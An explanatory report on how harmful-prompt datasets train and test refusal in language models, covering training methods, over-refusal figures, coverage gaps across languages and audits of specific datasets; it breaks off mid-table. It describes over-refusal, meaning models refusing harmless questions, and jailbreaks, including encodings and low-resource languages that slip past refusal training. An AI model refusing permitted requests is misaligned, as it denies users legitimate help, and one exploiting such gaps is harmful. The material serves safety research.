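# How the makeup of harmful-prompt datasets shapes what language models learn to refuse

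## How does a set of harmful prompts teach a model to refuse?

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this in pretraining, when developers train it on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, in many languages and on nearly every subject. A model that has had only pretraining does not consistently refuse any kind of request, so developers train it further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Refusal training is any training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

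Training a model to refuse uses a harmful-prompt dataset, a collection of requests (prompts) that the model should not fully comply with. Some of the prompts come from red-teaming, in which people look for a model's failures by trying to make it produce harmful output. Other language models write many of the rest.

No dataset can include every possible harmful request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) argue in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that because nobody can add every rephrasing of every request, training has to rely on the model generalizing from a few examples of each harmful behaviour. Their argument concerns wording, but it also applies to languages, kinds of harm and local customs. Researchers who study these datasets try to find out how far models generalize.

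### How the training works

A harmful prompt on its own teaches a model nothing about refusing. Somebody has to attach an answer to it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of prompts and replies, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that each reply becomes more probable after its prompt. For a harmful prompt, the reply is a refusal, which can be very plain. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) drew the answer to every harmful query from a list of 20 stock refusals, and added two harmless queries for every harmful one. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) mixed 200 harmful queries with 1,800 ordinary instructions. The harmless queries and ordinary instructions keep the model from learning to refuse everything.

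The content of the refusal also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on the reasons for declining wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on a stock refusal phrase. This held for safety sets of 256 to 2,048 examples.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with comparisons between answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did it. Hired workers talked with a model and tried to provoke harmful replies. At each turn the system offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. A second model, the preference model, learned from many such choices to give any reply a score. Under the usual formula, a person prefers a reply with score $r_1$ to one with score $r_2$ with probability $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$.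 People would then prefer a polite refusal with a score of 2 to a harmful answer with a score of 0 about 88% of the time. In the last step, the main model writes replies, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more frequent.

This procedure does not require anyone to write a refusal. The model moves towards refusing because refusals score well, and their scores depend on the pairs used to train the preference model. Bai and colleagues' workers always steered towards the worse reply, which explored bad behaviour thoroughly but produced data that the team called "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". The team also collected separate comparisons for helpfulness. A preference model trained mainly on one collection did much worse than chance on the other, while one trained on a mixture learned both.

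Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same sort of pairs and drops the preference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can express the reward through the model's own probabilities. Each pair then contributes a single loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{a}{b}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the probability that the model in training now gives to the preferred answer, divided by the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives to it. $b$ is the same ratio for the other answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point. At the start, both ratios are 1, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves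 that of the harmful answer, then with $\beta$ at 1 the loss falls to 0.22. Each pair raises the probability of one answer and lowers that of the other, and its effect is strongest where the model still ranks the two wrongly.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built the RefusEU dataset for this purpose in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Each record contains a question, a chosen answer that refuses, and a rejected answer that complies. The DPO data in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) also include the opposite kind of pair, in which a harmless prompt has a helpful chosen answer and a rejected answer that refuses needlessly. The harmful answers in that dataset came only from the model being trained, and most of the harmful prompts yielded no pair because the model never complied with them.

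Results also depend on the training method. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that, in a Hausa experiment, a model wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts after SFT on the researchers' "gold" data alone. Adding DPO cut this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt, though about 95% of its refusals were now of low linguistic quality. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the method changes how refusal works inside the model. A comparison between two datasets therefore means little unless the training method is the same for both.

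### Guard models and tests

Harmful prompts are also used to train guard models, which are separate classifiers that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A guard model learns to produce a label instead of a refusal. Gaps in the data harm guard models too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) audited the answers to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a training set for guard models, and found no refusals that were themselves harmful. Such data doesn't teach a guard model to distinguish an answer that sounds like a refusal from an answer that is safe.

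Researchers also use harmful prompts to test finished models. They send a model the prompts, either unchanged or turned into jailbreaks, and judge its responses. Jailbreaks are prompts or conversations that get a model to give an answer its training taught it to refuse. The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that a model answers harmfully, so lower is safer. Its counterpart is over-refusal, which is refusing a request that is actually harmless.

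Suppose a test has 200 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. The model answers 30 of the harmful prompts harmfully, refuses 150 and replies to the other 20 with nonsense. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 30/200, or 15%. If it also refuses 12 of the harmless prompts, its over-refusal rate is 12%. A model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%, so neither figure means much alone. The 20 nonsense replies also keep the ASR down, even though they aren't refusals. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) labels such replies "invalid".

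A test for over-refusal needs harmless prompts that look harmful. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest, which has 250 of these and 200 unsafe prompts.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured both rates in one experiment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 reworded harmful requests, each paired with the same short refusal, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They counted an attack as successful if any of 20 rewordings of a request drew a harmful answer. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, the ASR fell from 74% to 24% and over-refusal rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the ASR was zero and over-refusal was 22%. At 30%, the model refused 61% of the borderline harmless requests, with no further drop in the ASR.

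Adding harmless data is one remedy, but which examples are added seems to matter more than how many. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to models picking up cues from harmful prompts that also occur in harmless ones. In that paper, 248 harmless examples containing those cues balanced safety and usefulness better than about 22,000 generic ones.

In practice, the same collection can supply both training and test prompts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) built its training data from HarmBench, a test set, and measured the results on other collections. Deng and colleagues took 300 of the 315 English prompts in their test set, MultiJail, from the Anthropic dataset released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The 200 harmful training queries in *Think Before Refusal* came from the same dataset.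 If a model trains on one of these two sets and does well on the other, that doesn't show that it can refuse anything very new.

### What a dataset covers

The makeup of a harmful-prompt dataset has four dimensions: language, culture, harm category and phrasing.

A language slice is the part of a multilingual dataset in one language. Most slices begin with a seed prompt, an original that people or programs translate, paraphrase or otherwise vary. A translated prompt has the same content as the seed in another language. For a localized prompt, the writer rewrites the content around people, groups, events or customs of the target culture. A dataset can therefore include many languages but little cultural variety if every slice is a translation of the same American examples. Harm categories come from a harm taxonomy, the list of kinds of harm that the makers use to build or label the dataset.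 Phrasing covers everything else about how a request comes across, such as whether it is a blunt question or a story, whether it uses slang or technical vocabulary, and how careful the spelling is.

Languages differ greatly in resource level, the amount of text and number of tools that exist for them. Researchers often measure it by a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. Deng and colleagues call a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. About 100 languages fall below 0.1%, according to *UnifiedCrawl* (2024). The table combines shares from *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) with shares for African languages from Marx and Dunaiski's *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026).

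| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Level by these cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.37% | high |
| Spanish | 4.64% | high |
| Arabic | 0.66% | medium |
| Hindi | 0.20% | medium |
| Afrikaans, Kiswahili | 0.0095% each | low |
| isiZulu | 0.0011% | low |
| Yoruba | 0.0009% | low |
| isiXhosa | 0.0007% | low |

The labels are rough. Common Crawl counts each document under its main language, as identified by a program that recognizes 160 languages. The cut-offs also vary. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) has a fourth level, "extremely low", for languages below 0.01%, which would include every African language in the table. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) classes everything from 0.01% to 1% as medium. Krasnodębska and colleagues class Polish and Czech as low-resource, which makes sense compared with German but very little sense compared with isiXhosa.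 A language with a small share of the web can also have many speakers. Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource but report that it has 285 million native speakers.

Each added dimension multiplies the number of possible combinations, so gaps grow quickly. Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU from 14 harm categories, 10 styles of phrasing and 12 European languages, which makes 14 × 10 × 12 = 1,680 combinations. A set in English alone can cover at most 140 of them, or one in twelve. More English prompts would leave the other 1,540 empty, and RefusEU's English training slice, with 2,889 pairs, already averages about 20 per combination. This count also doesn't account for culture. The researchers generated prompts by the same procedure in every language, and they concede that synthetic data may miss cultural nuances.

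### Narrow lessons or a general concept

Whether the 1,540 empty places matter depends on what a model learns from the 140. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known reason to worry that they do. Pretraining uses a larger and more diverse body of text than safety training, so a model gains many abilities that no safety example covers. A model may therefore be able to interpret a request it has not been trained to decline, in which case "the model responds, but without safety considerations". The paper calls this mismatched generalization. Its clearest example is a text encoding that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 could read, but in which they failed to refuse harmful requests. Deng and colleagues apply the idea to languages, since multilingual ability comes from pretraining while safety training has been mostly in English.

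Wei and colleagues inferred the gap from the models' behaviour, without seeing the companies' safety data, and they say only that such inputs were "likely" missing. They also describe a different failure, competing objectives, in which training to be helpful and follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. More varied prompts would not necessarily fix that. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) attempts to separate such causes by examining which domains each stage of training covers.

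The rival possibility is that a few examples are enough to teach a general concept of harm. After pretraining, a model has read a great deal about crime, cruelty and what people think of them. Refusal training may only have to connect that knowledge to refusing. If so, a new language or an unusual phrasing would need no examples of its own, as long as the model recognized the request. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that adding only 500 to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones made models substantially less harmful. Andriushchenko and Flammarion acknowledge that refusal carries over to many rephrasings absent from the training data. Researchers have also found a "refusal direction" in models' internal activations, which separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. A single shared direction is roughly what we would expect if the model had learned a general concept.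 The main problem for this view is over-refusal, since a model with a sound concept of harm should not refuse a harmless question because it contains an alarming word.

If the model has learned a general concept, its ASR should be about as low on combinations missing from the training data as on those present, and adding the missing combinations should change little. If it has learned narrow lessons, its ASR should rise as requests become less like the training examples, and adding the missing combinations should lower it. The answer may differ across the four dimensions. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests in English might readily refuse them in Spanish but still fail to recognize an insult that only people in one country would understand.

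The cleanest test of what a dataset teaches is to add or withhold part of it while keeping the model and training method fixed. Even then, a difference in results between languages can have other causes. Weak pretraining in a language can stop a model from recognizing a harmful request or giving a usable harmful answer. A poor translation may remove the harmful part of a request, and an unreliable judge may misclassify the reply.

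## What do public and company prompt sets contain?

A gap in the training data can explain a failure to refuse only if the gap exists. Anyone can check an open dataset by reading its prompts, but outsiders have little more than a few general statements about the sets that companies use on their current models.

### Who writes the prompts

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic count of open safety datasets. In January 2024 they published a website listing 44 datasets and asked other researchers what was missing, which brought in 51 more. They found another 49 through the references in the papers behind those 95. The 144 datasets date from June 2018 to December 2024, and all consist of text that anyone can download.

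The review defines safety broadly, so not all of its datasets contain harmful prompts. Of the datasets, 33 measure social bias and 23 concern ethics and values. Separately, 53 cover several kinds of safety and 25 cover just one. The shares for harmful-prompt datasets alone could therefore differ somewhat from those for the whole review.

Researchers created 112 of the 144 datasets only to evaluate models. Just six consist of good exchanges between users and models, made specifically for training. We therefore know much more about the prompts researchers use to test finished models than about the data used to train them.

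People wrote 70 of the datasets by hand, mostly the researchers who wrote the accompanying papers. Another 26 come from templates, which are sentences with slots for different words. Of the 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024, 21 were written entirely by language models, usually a version of GPT-3.5. Very few datasets record people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Röttger and colleagues doubt that invented prompts capture the messiness of real conversations. They also point out that vulnerable people can come to harm without any malicious intent. Unlike a researcher who invents a harmful request, a confused or desperate user may not know that the request is harmful.

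Röttger and colleagues name two exceptions, WildGuard and WildJailbreak, which draw on real users' prompts. But language models wrote every prompt and response in DiagSafe, a newer test set that *Beyond Binary Labels* introduced in October 2026. This keeps private conversations out of the data, but it also means that none of the prompts come from real users.

### Which languages the prompts are in

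Of the 144 datasets in SafetyPrompts, 113 are in English only and ten are in Chinese only. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one single-language dataset each, and the other 16 datasets combine English with other languages. One of those 16 covers 106 languages, but its makers machine-translated the test cases from English. The remaining 143 datasets together cover 31 languages.

Research papers are similarly skewed toward English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and discarded 28% of them as irrelevant. Among the rest, English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese was the second most studied language, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which also covered about 30 other languages. Half of the English-only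 papers don't name the language they study, while every paper on other languages does. The team searched only the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where they expected more linguistic variety than at other AI venues, so the field as a whole may be even more skewed.

Coverage is also very uneven among languages other than English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 studies and counted 111 languages in their datasets. That total overstates the breadth of coverage, because one dataset with 107 languages must account for nearly all of it. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese and Tagalog appear in one each. About 90% of the datasets include at least one language from the best-resourced of six classes, but only 7.7% include any from the class with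 almost no digital text.

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a survey in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, examines where the text in 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, comes from. Of these, 27 concern safety and ten measure general language ability. Native speakers supplied all the text for eight of the 37. Two are entirely translated from English, two are entirely synthetic, and 25 mix these methods. Translation from English is the most common method.

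Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. People who can write test material in these languages evidently exist, so a shortage of them can't fully explain the gap.

The survey also scored every benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine features. The safety benchmarks scored lowest on dialect and mixing languages within a conversation, averaging 0.44, and 18 of the 27 scored zero. They averaged 0.81 on harm categories that came from the local culture. These scores are rough. When a second person rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two raters gave the same score only 51% of the time, and agreement was especially poor on how much of the data was native.

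### Which harms they cover

It is hard to say which harms the datasets cover overall, because their makers categorize harms differently. Krasnodębska and colleagues found harm taxonomies with one to 44 categories and inconsistent names and definitions. Toxicity was the most common concern in their 43 studies. In *UnifiedBench*, De Sá, de Senna and colleagues describe AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench as the three most widely adopted sets of adversarial prompts, and report that their categories are incompatible. A researcher therefore can't simply add up the fraud prompts in all three.

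*RedBench* merges 37 existing datasets into one set of 29,362 samples, sorted under a shared taxonomy of 22 risk categories and 19 domains. The taxonomy makes results easier to compare and empty categories easier to spot, but merging doesn't add prompts for a harm that all 37 datasets missed.

The larger open training sets have more examples per category, though not necessarily more variety. According to *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), BeaverTails has over 333,000 question-answer pairs in 14 harm categories, with separate judgements of how helpful and how harmless the answers are. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model, describes a test set with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. That description fits PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset related to BeaverTails.

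Training sets for guard models have also become very large, mostly by building on English data. WildGuard's data is entirely in English. Mustafa and Wu report that PolyGuard has 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, and that 77% of them are machine translations of material with English labels. DuoGuard's base model supports 29 languages, but 81.4% of its seed data is English, and the rest is French, Spanish and German. CultureGuard used a language model to adapt English samples to other cultures, then machine-translated the results to reach 386,000 samples.

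### Anthropic's red-team transcripts

Anthropic has published one large set and described in detail how it was made. The set contains 38,961 conversations that 324 US crowdworkers had with the company's models between November 2021 and June 2022. Ganguli and colleagues recruited nearly all of the workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of over 600 conversations each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Of the 115 who filled in a survey about themselves, 94 were white, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. None of the 115 was under 25.

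The team gave workers open-ended instructions to talk with an AI assistant and "to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It deliberately did not define harm, but it listed a few example topics and asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Workers could avoid any subject they found too upsetting. Those on Mechanical Turk earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, so they could earn more by working quickly, and some reused a template for requesting insults, changing only a word or two each time.

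To find out which harms resulted, the team had reviewers label 1,000 of the conversations, with up to two of 20 labels for each. The five most common were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. Reviewers often used the label "other", which suggests that 20 labels were not enough. The instructions probably explain part of the mix of topics, because people told to make a chatbot offensive and allowed to choose their own topics will produce a lot of insults and prejudice.

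Ganguli and colleagues report several gaps in their data. They saw no attempts to obtain harmful programs, although the models had been trained partly on computer code. The data also lack some role-playing requests that Anthropic's staff had found to work. Before publishing the set, the team removed conversations that seemed to contain personal details. The labels of success are also uncertain, because agreement on how well an attack had worked was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

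### An audit of Anthropic's preference data

Anthropic separately released the Helpful and Harmless dataset, the pairs of replies that Bai and colleagues used to train preference models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited it. By then, the dataset had over 1,000 citations, and developers had used it to train more than 200 models.

The auditors read a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 conversations in the harmless part and classified the replies workers had preferred. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. One auditor judged each conversation, so the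 exact shares depend on individual judgement, but acceptable replies would remain a small minority under any reasonable reading.

This happens because the data consists of comparisons. Each pair records only which of two replies is worse, and both can be bad. The damage should be greater in SFT than in DPO, because SFT trains the model to copy the whole preferred reply. Many developers use both methods, one after the other, as the auditors did in their own experiments.

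Some prompts in the dataset were not harmful, such as a question about what to spell in alphabet soup, while others concerned violent crime. The dataset has no labels for severity, so both kinds count equally in training. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the "harmless" part, which consists of attempts to provoke harm, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the "helpful" part.

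To see whether this affected refusals, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on different versions of the data. They chose older models without extensive safety training so that any refusals would come from this dataset. One version had only the helpful part, one had all the data, and one left out every example whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms. The table shows how often each model refused the safe and the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

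| Model | Helpful part only (safe / unsafe) | Full data (safe / unsafe) | Without identity terms (safe / unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

The models clearly learned to refuse from the full data, but they also learned to refuse many harmless questions. Removing the identity terms reduced over-refusal in two of the three models. However, refusals of unsafe prompts fell in all three, so the filter may simply have made the models less likely to refuse prompts of any kind.

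In a second, more convincing test, the auditors took prompts about discrimination and changed only the group they mentioned. After training on the full data, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". This pattern broadly matches where the terms appear in the dataset. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may have counted some expressions of confusion, which the data also taught, as refusals. But confusion alone would not explain why the rate depends so heavily on the group.

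### Old prompts in new datasets

Newer datasets often take some or all of their content from older ones. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 did so, up from 10 of 43 the year before. QHarm, for example, comes entirely from the harmless part of Anthropic's preference data.

Some 2026 papers still build their tests from existing datasets. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) took 1,840 test questions from SORRY-Bench, XSTest and two parts of BeaverTails. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) also used existing datasets, citing their good reputation and suitability for the harms being tested.

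Researchers often reuse prompt sets across languages. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) translated TechHazardQA, which existed only in English, into seven languages. It then used MultiJail in English, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese to check whether its findings held elsewhere. Nearly all of MultiJail's seed prompts come from Anthropic's transcripts, so even the Arabic and Vietnamese checks depend largely on requests that American crowdworkers wrote in 2021 and 2022.

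Reusing the same English seed prompts across languages makes refusals easier to compare, because a difference between two languages can't come from one having had harder questions. But this design can't reveal harms that are missing from the seed prompts. And when ten datasets share their seeds, agreement among them is much weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

### How researchers choose prompts

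*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets, 12 of whom had made their own and 10 of whom had reused existing ones. Some of those who reused datasets had found little else available when they started. Others chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it and they needed the same prompts for a fair comparison, so each paper that uses a dataset gives later researchers a reason to use it too.

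People who drew on AdvBench or BeaverTails mostly accepted those datasets' definitions of harm along with the prompts. Others filtered their data with guard models and so adopted those classifiers' definitions. Some interviewees saw shortcomings in the datasets. One said that BeaverTails lists more than 100 harmful actions but that most of its sentences reword the same few. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels.

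Much of the rest depends on the researchers' personal judgement. One researcher focused on illegal activities because he thought them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another, building a dataset about social stigmas, collected candidates from people and papers, then kept those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Both decisions are defensible, but a user of the finished dataset may never learn about them. The second also builds a cultural limit into the data, even before it is translated.

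How researchers think about the task also matters. Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search for prompts that make a model fail. This approach favors prompts that work against the model, which may be quite different from what ordinary users ask. Nineteen covered only single requests, not longer conversations.

All 22 interviewees had backgrounds in computer science, and none reported working with experts from other fields specifically on red-teaming. One said that some categories, such as instructions for making poison gas, need professionals to judge whether an answer is accurate. The sample is skewed toward academics, however. Fifteen interviewees were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part, so the study explains academic datasets much better than company ones.

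### What companies disclose

Companies have seldom described their prompt sets in as much detail as Anthropic did in 2022. Röttger and colleagues examined 29 model releases from the top of a public leaderboard in July 2024. Developers reported safety results for 16 of them. They used undisclosed test data for 11 of those 16, and for three of those 11 they used no other data. The release publications for the other 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, contained no safety results.

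These figures concern tests. For training, Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published technical reports on them. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports mentioned safety training and red-teaming in more than one language. Companies may have done such work without reporting it, and both counts are now more than a year old.

The most recent industry-wide statement is *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, published in July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) According to the brief, safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages", and where it does, it covers only a handful of high-resource ones. The brief does not break this down by company or language, or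 give the number of prompts.

None of these three publications reports how many harmful prompts any current commercial model was trained on, how those prompts divide among languages and kinds of harm, what share are translations, or who wrote them.

The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons for keeping tests in the most dangerous areas secret. Test questions can contain technical details that would help an attacker, and export-control law may restrict who can see them. Published questions also tend to end up in training data, after which a good score means little. A leak of the English original can spoil its translations too.

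These are good reasons to keep the questions private, but they don't apply to a count of prompts by language and harm category, which wouldn't help attackers. The brief proposes, as future work, standard rules under which companies would publish their methods and overall results while keeping sensitive items private. Until companies publish such counts, an outsider who sees a commercial model refuse a request in Hindi can't tell whether the model learned to refuse from Hindi examples or carried the refusal over from English.

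## How sound is the data behind a claim of language coverage?

Even a count of prompts by language would not show how good the prompts are. A dataset advertised as having 20,000 examples in 14 languages may have only a few hundred prompts in one of them, all machine-translated and checked by a single person. A developer who cites the dataset as evidence of safety in that language may have looked only at the totals.

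*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, August 2026) audits 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French. One of them, Marx and Dunaiski's study, retests existing prompts, so the audit counts 20 datasets. Some resources include two of the three languages, so there are 25 language slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

### How the audit worked

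A dataset's makers may have hired native speakers for French but used machine translation for a language they added later. Onuoha and colleagues therefore filled in a separate 31-field form for each language in a dataset. They read the methods and the tables for each language in the dataset's paper, then read its web page, and then opened the released files. When these sources disagreed, they relied on the paper for where the data came from and on the files for what is publicly available. These checks caught mistakes in their own notes, such as listing a dataset under Hausa when it contains no Hausa.

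They looked for six kinds of gap:

- provenance, when text that looks native turns out to be a machine translation from English
- annotation, when the makers don't report how often people agreed on the labels for that language
- access, when the data is unreleased, available only on request or without a licence
- harm coverage, when whole categories of harm are missing
- reuse, when supposedly separate datasets contain the same text
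- measured quality, when a study's own scores are worse for one language than for another

The team used written criteria to rate each gap in each slice as none, mild, moderate or severe. For provenance, "native" means people originally wrote the text in that language.

### Which harms each language covers

The 20 datasets sort harms in at least ten incompatible ways, so the team mapped them all onto six categories. The table shows the best kind of data available for each.

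| Harm category | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | native | native | native |
| Harassment | native | native | native |
| Self-harm | none | adapted translation | native |
| Extremism | none | native, in part | translated |
| Sexual content | translated | adapted translation | native |
| Misinformation | translated or synthetic | native | translated |

French and Swahili each have native data in four categories, and Hausa has it in two. The team found no Hausa data on self-harm, either native or translated. They consider self-harm and sexual content the most urgent gaps in Swahili and Hausa, because people often talk about these subjects in idioms and euphemisms that a translated prompt would miss. That is plausible, though the audit doesn't measure it.

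The data is less useful for refusal training than the table suggests. All the native data in the Hausa and Swahili columns consists of social-media posts and similar passages with labels such as "hate" or "abusive". These can train a classifier to recognize abuse, but they aren't requests to a chatbot, so somebody would have to write requests and refusals around them. French has a native red-teaming set of about 900 prompts. The only native Hausa prompts in the audit are 14 from a test called LSR, which one author wrote without review by a native speaker. They don't appear in the table because they concern violence against individuals, which falls outside the audit's definition of extremism. With only 14 prompts, one changed answer moves the refusal rate by about seven percentage points.

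Some of the Swahili data also contains a lot of English. The misinformation entry depends on a dataset with 211 tweets purely in Swahili and 6,345 that mix the two languages. The mixed tweets are useful because many people write that way, but they don't show how a classifier would handle Swahili alone.

Newer work has added translated text, but no text originally written in the languages covered. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026, contains nearly 2,000 prompts each in Hausa and Swahili, about half of them harmful. A language model wrote the prompts in English, and three native speakers from the country concerned labelled each one as safe or unsafe. Google Translate then translated the prompts, and annotators reviewed the results. The researchers warned annotators to expect material about self-harm, so AfriGuard may fill the empty Hausa entry on that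 topic, though only with translations.

### Unchecked labels, missing files and repeated tweets

Only six of the 25 slices have a published figure for how well people agreed on the labels in that language. On the scales used, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hausa has the highest figures, 0.75 and 0.66, from two datasets. The one French figure is about 0.47, and the three Swahili figures are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.13.

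The lowest figure comes from XtremeSpeech, a dataset that the team otherwise praises. Its makers asked Kenyan fact-checkers to sort passages as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Onuoha and colleagues think the annotators disagreed because these categories, designed for comparisons between countries, don't match distinctions that Kenyans make. If so, more careful annotators wouldn't help much. In at least one other dataset, the makers had few people label each item to limit exposure to abuse. This is a good reason, but it means nobody can check the labels.

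Access problems are worst in Hausa. The NaijaOffens web page lists 17,150 labelled tweets, but the folder that should contain them does not exist. Another Hausa dataset is available only on request, and the paper describing it does not include its size.

The gap in TukaBench is harder to spot because the data is online and looks complete. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 986 prompts in each of seven African languages, but the audit found only 300 in Hausa. All 300 come from JailbreakBench, an English test set. They consist of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in translation, plus 100 harmful prompts adapted to African settings. The missing 686 are 343 prompts that people in Nigeria wrote about local harms and a second version of each that mixes in English. The Hausa download therefore contains none of the prompts that originated in Africa.

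According to the audit, the makers have not uploaded these parts. But they may have uploaded and then withdrawn them, since an activity log on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the data, has an entry titled "Remove afrijail-mono and afrijail-cs configs", with no reason given. The problem probably affects other languages besides Hausa. The same page lists a copy of the dataset with about 2,400 rows, 300 for each of the seven African languages and English. The audit's claim that such shortfalls occur only in the low-resource language is unreliable, because TukaBench also includes Swahili and the audit examined only the Hausa portion.

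Reuse is most serious in Swahili. AfriHate's Swahili data consists of relabelled tweets from AfriSenti, which covers positive and negative sentiment, PolitiKweli, which covers political misinformation, and a third collection. Another team merged the same three sources into a set of 101,014 items on political hate speech. One pool of tweets therefore appears in four datasets under four sets of labels. Adding up the items would roughly quadruple the apparent amount of Swahili data, and if a classifier is trained on one of the four and tested on another, its training data may include the test items. French benchmarks also share material, mainly English seed prompts.

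### UbuntuGuard: one pipeline, very different translations

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a test for guard models, provides the audit's only direct comparison of quality. It is based on English queries that doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries wrote for a Google project. OpenAI's GPT-5 turned each query into a policy, a list of five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond in the expert's country. Two other models wrote conversations in which the chatbot followed or broke the policy. Google Translate then put the policies and conversations into local languages.

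The team checked the translations with a GPT-based scorer. One native speaker each of Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Igbo also reviewed 20 examples apiece. The team compared these reviews with the scores and settled on 70 as the lowest score at which a policy reliably kept its meaning.

| Language | Country | Policy score | Conversation score | Test pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe | Ghana | 95.33 | 96.93 | 345 of 345 |
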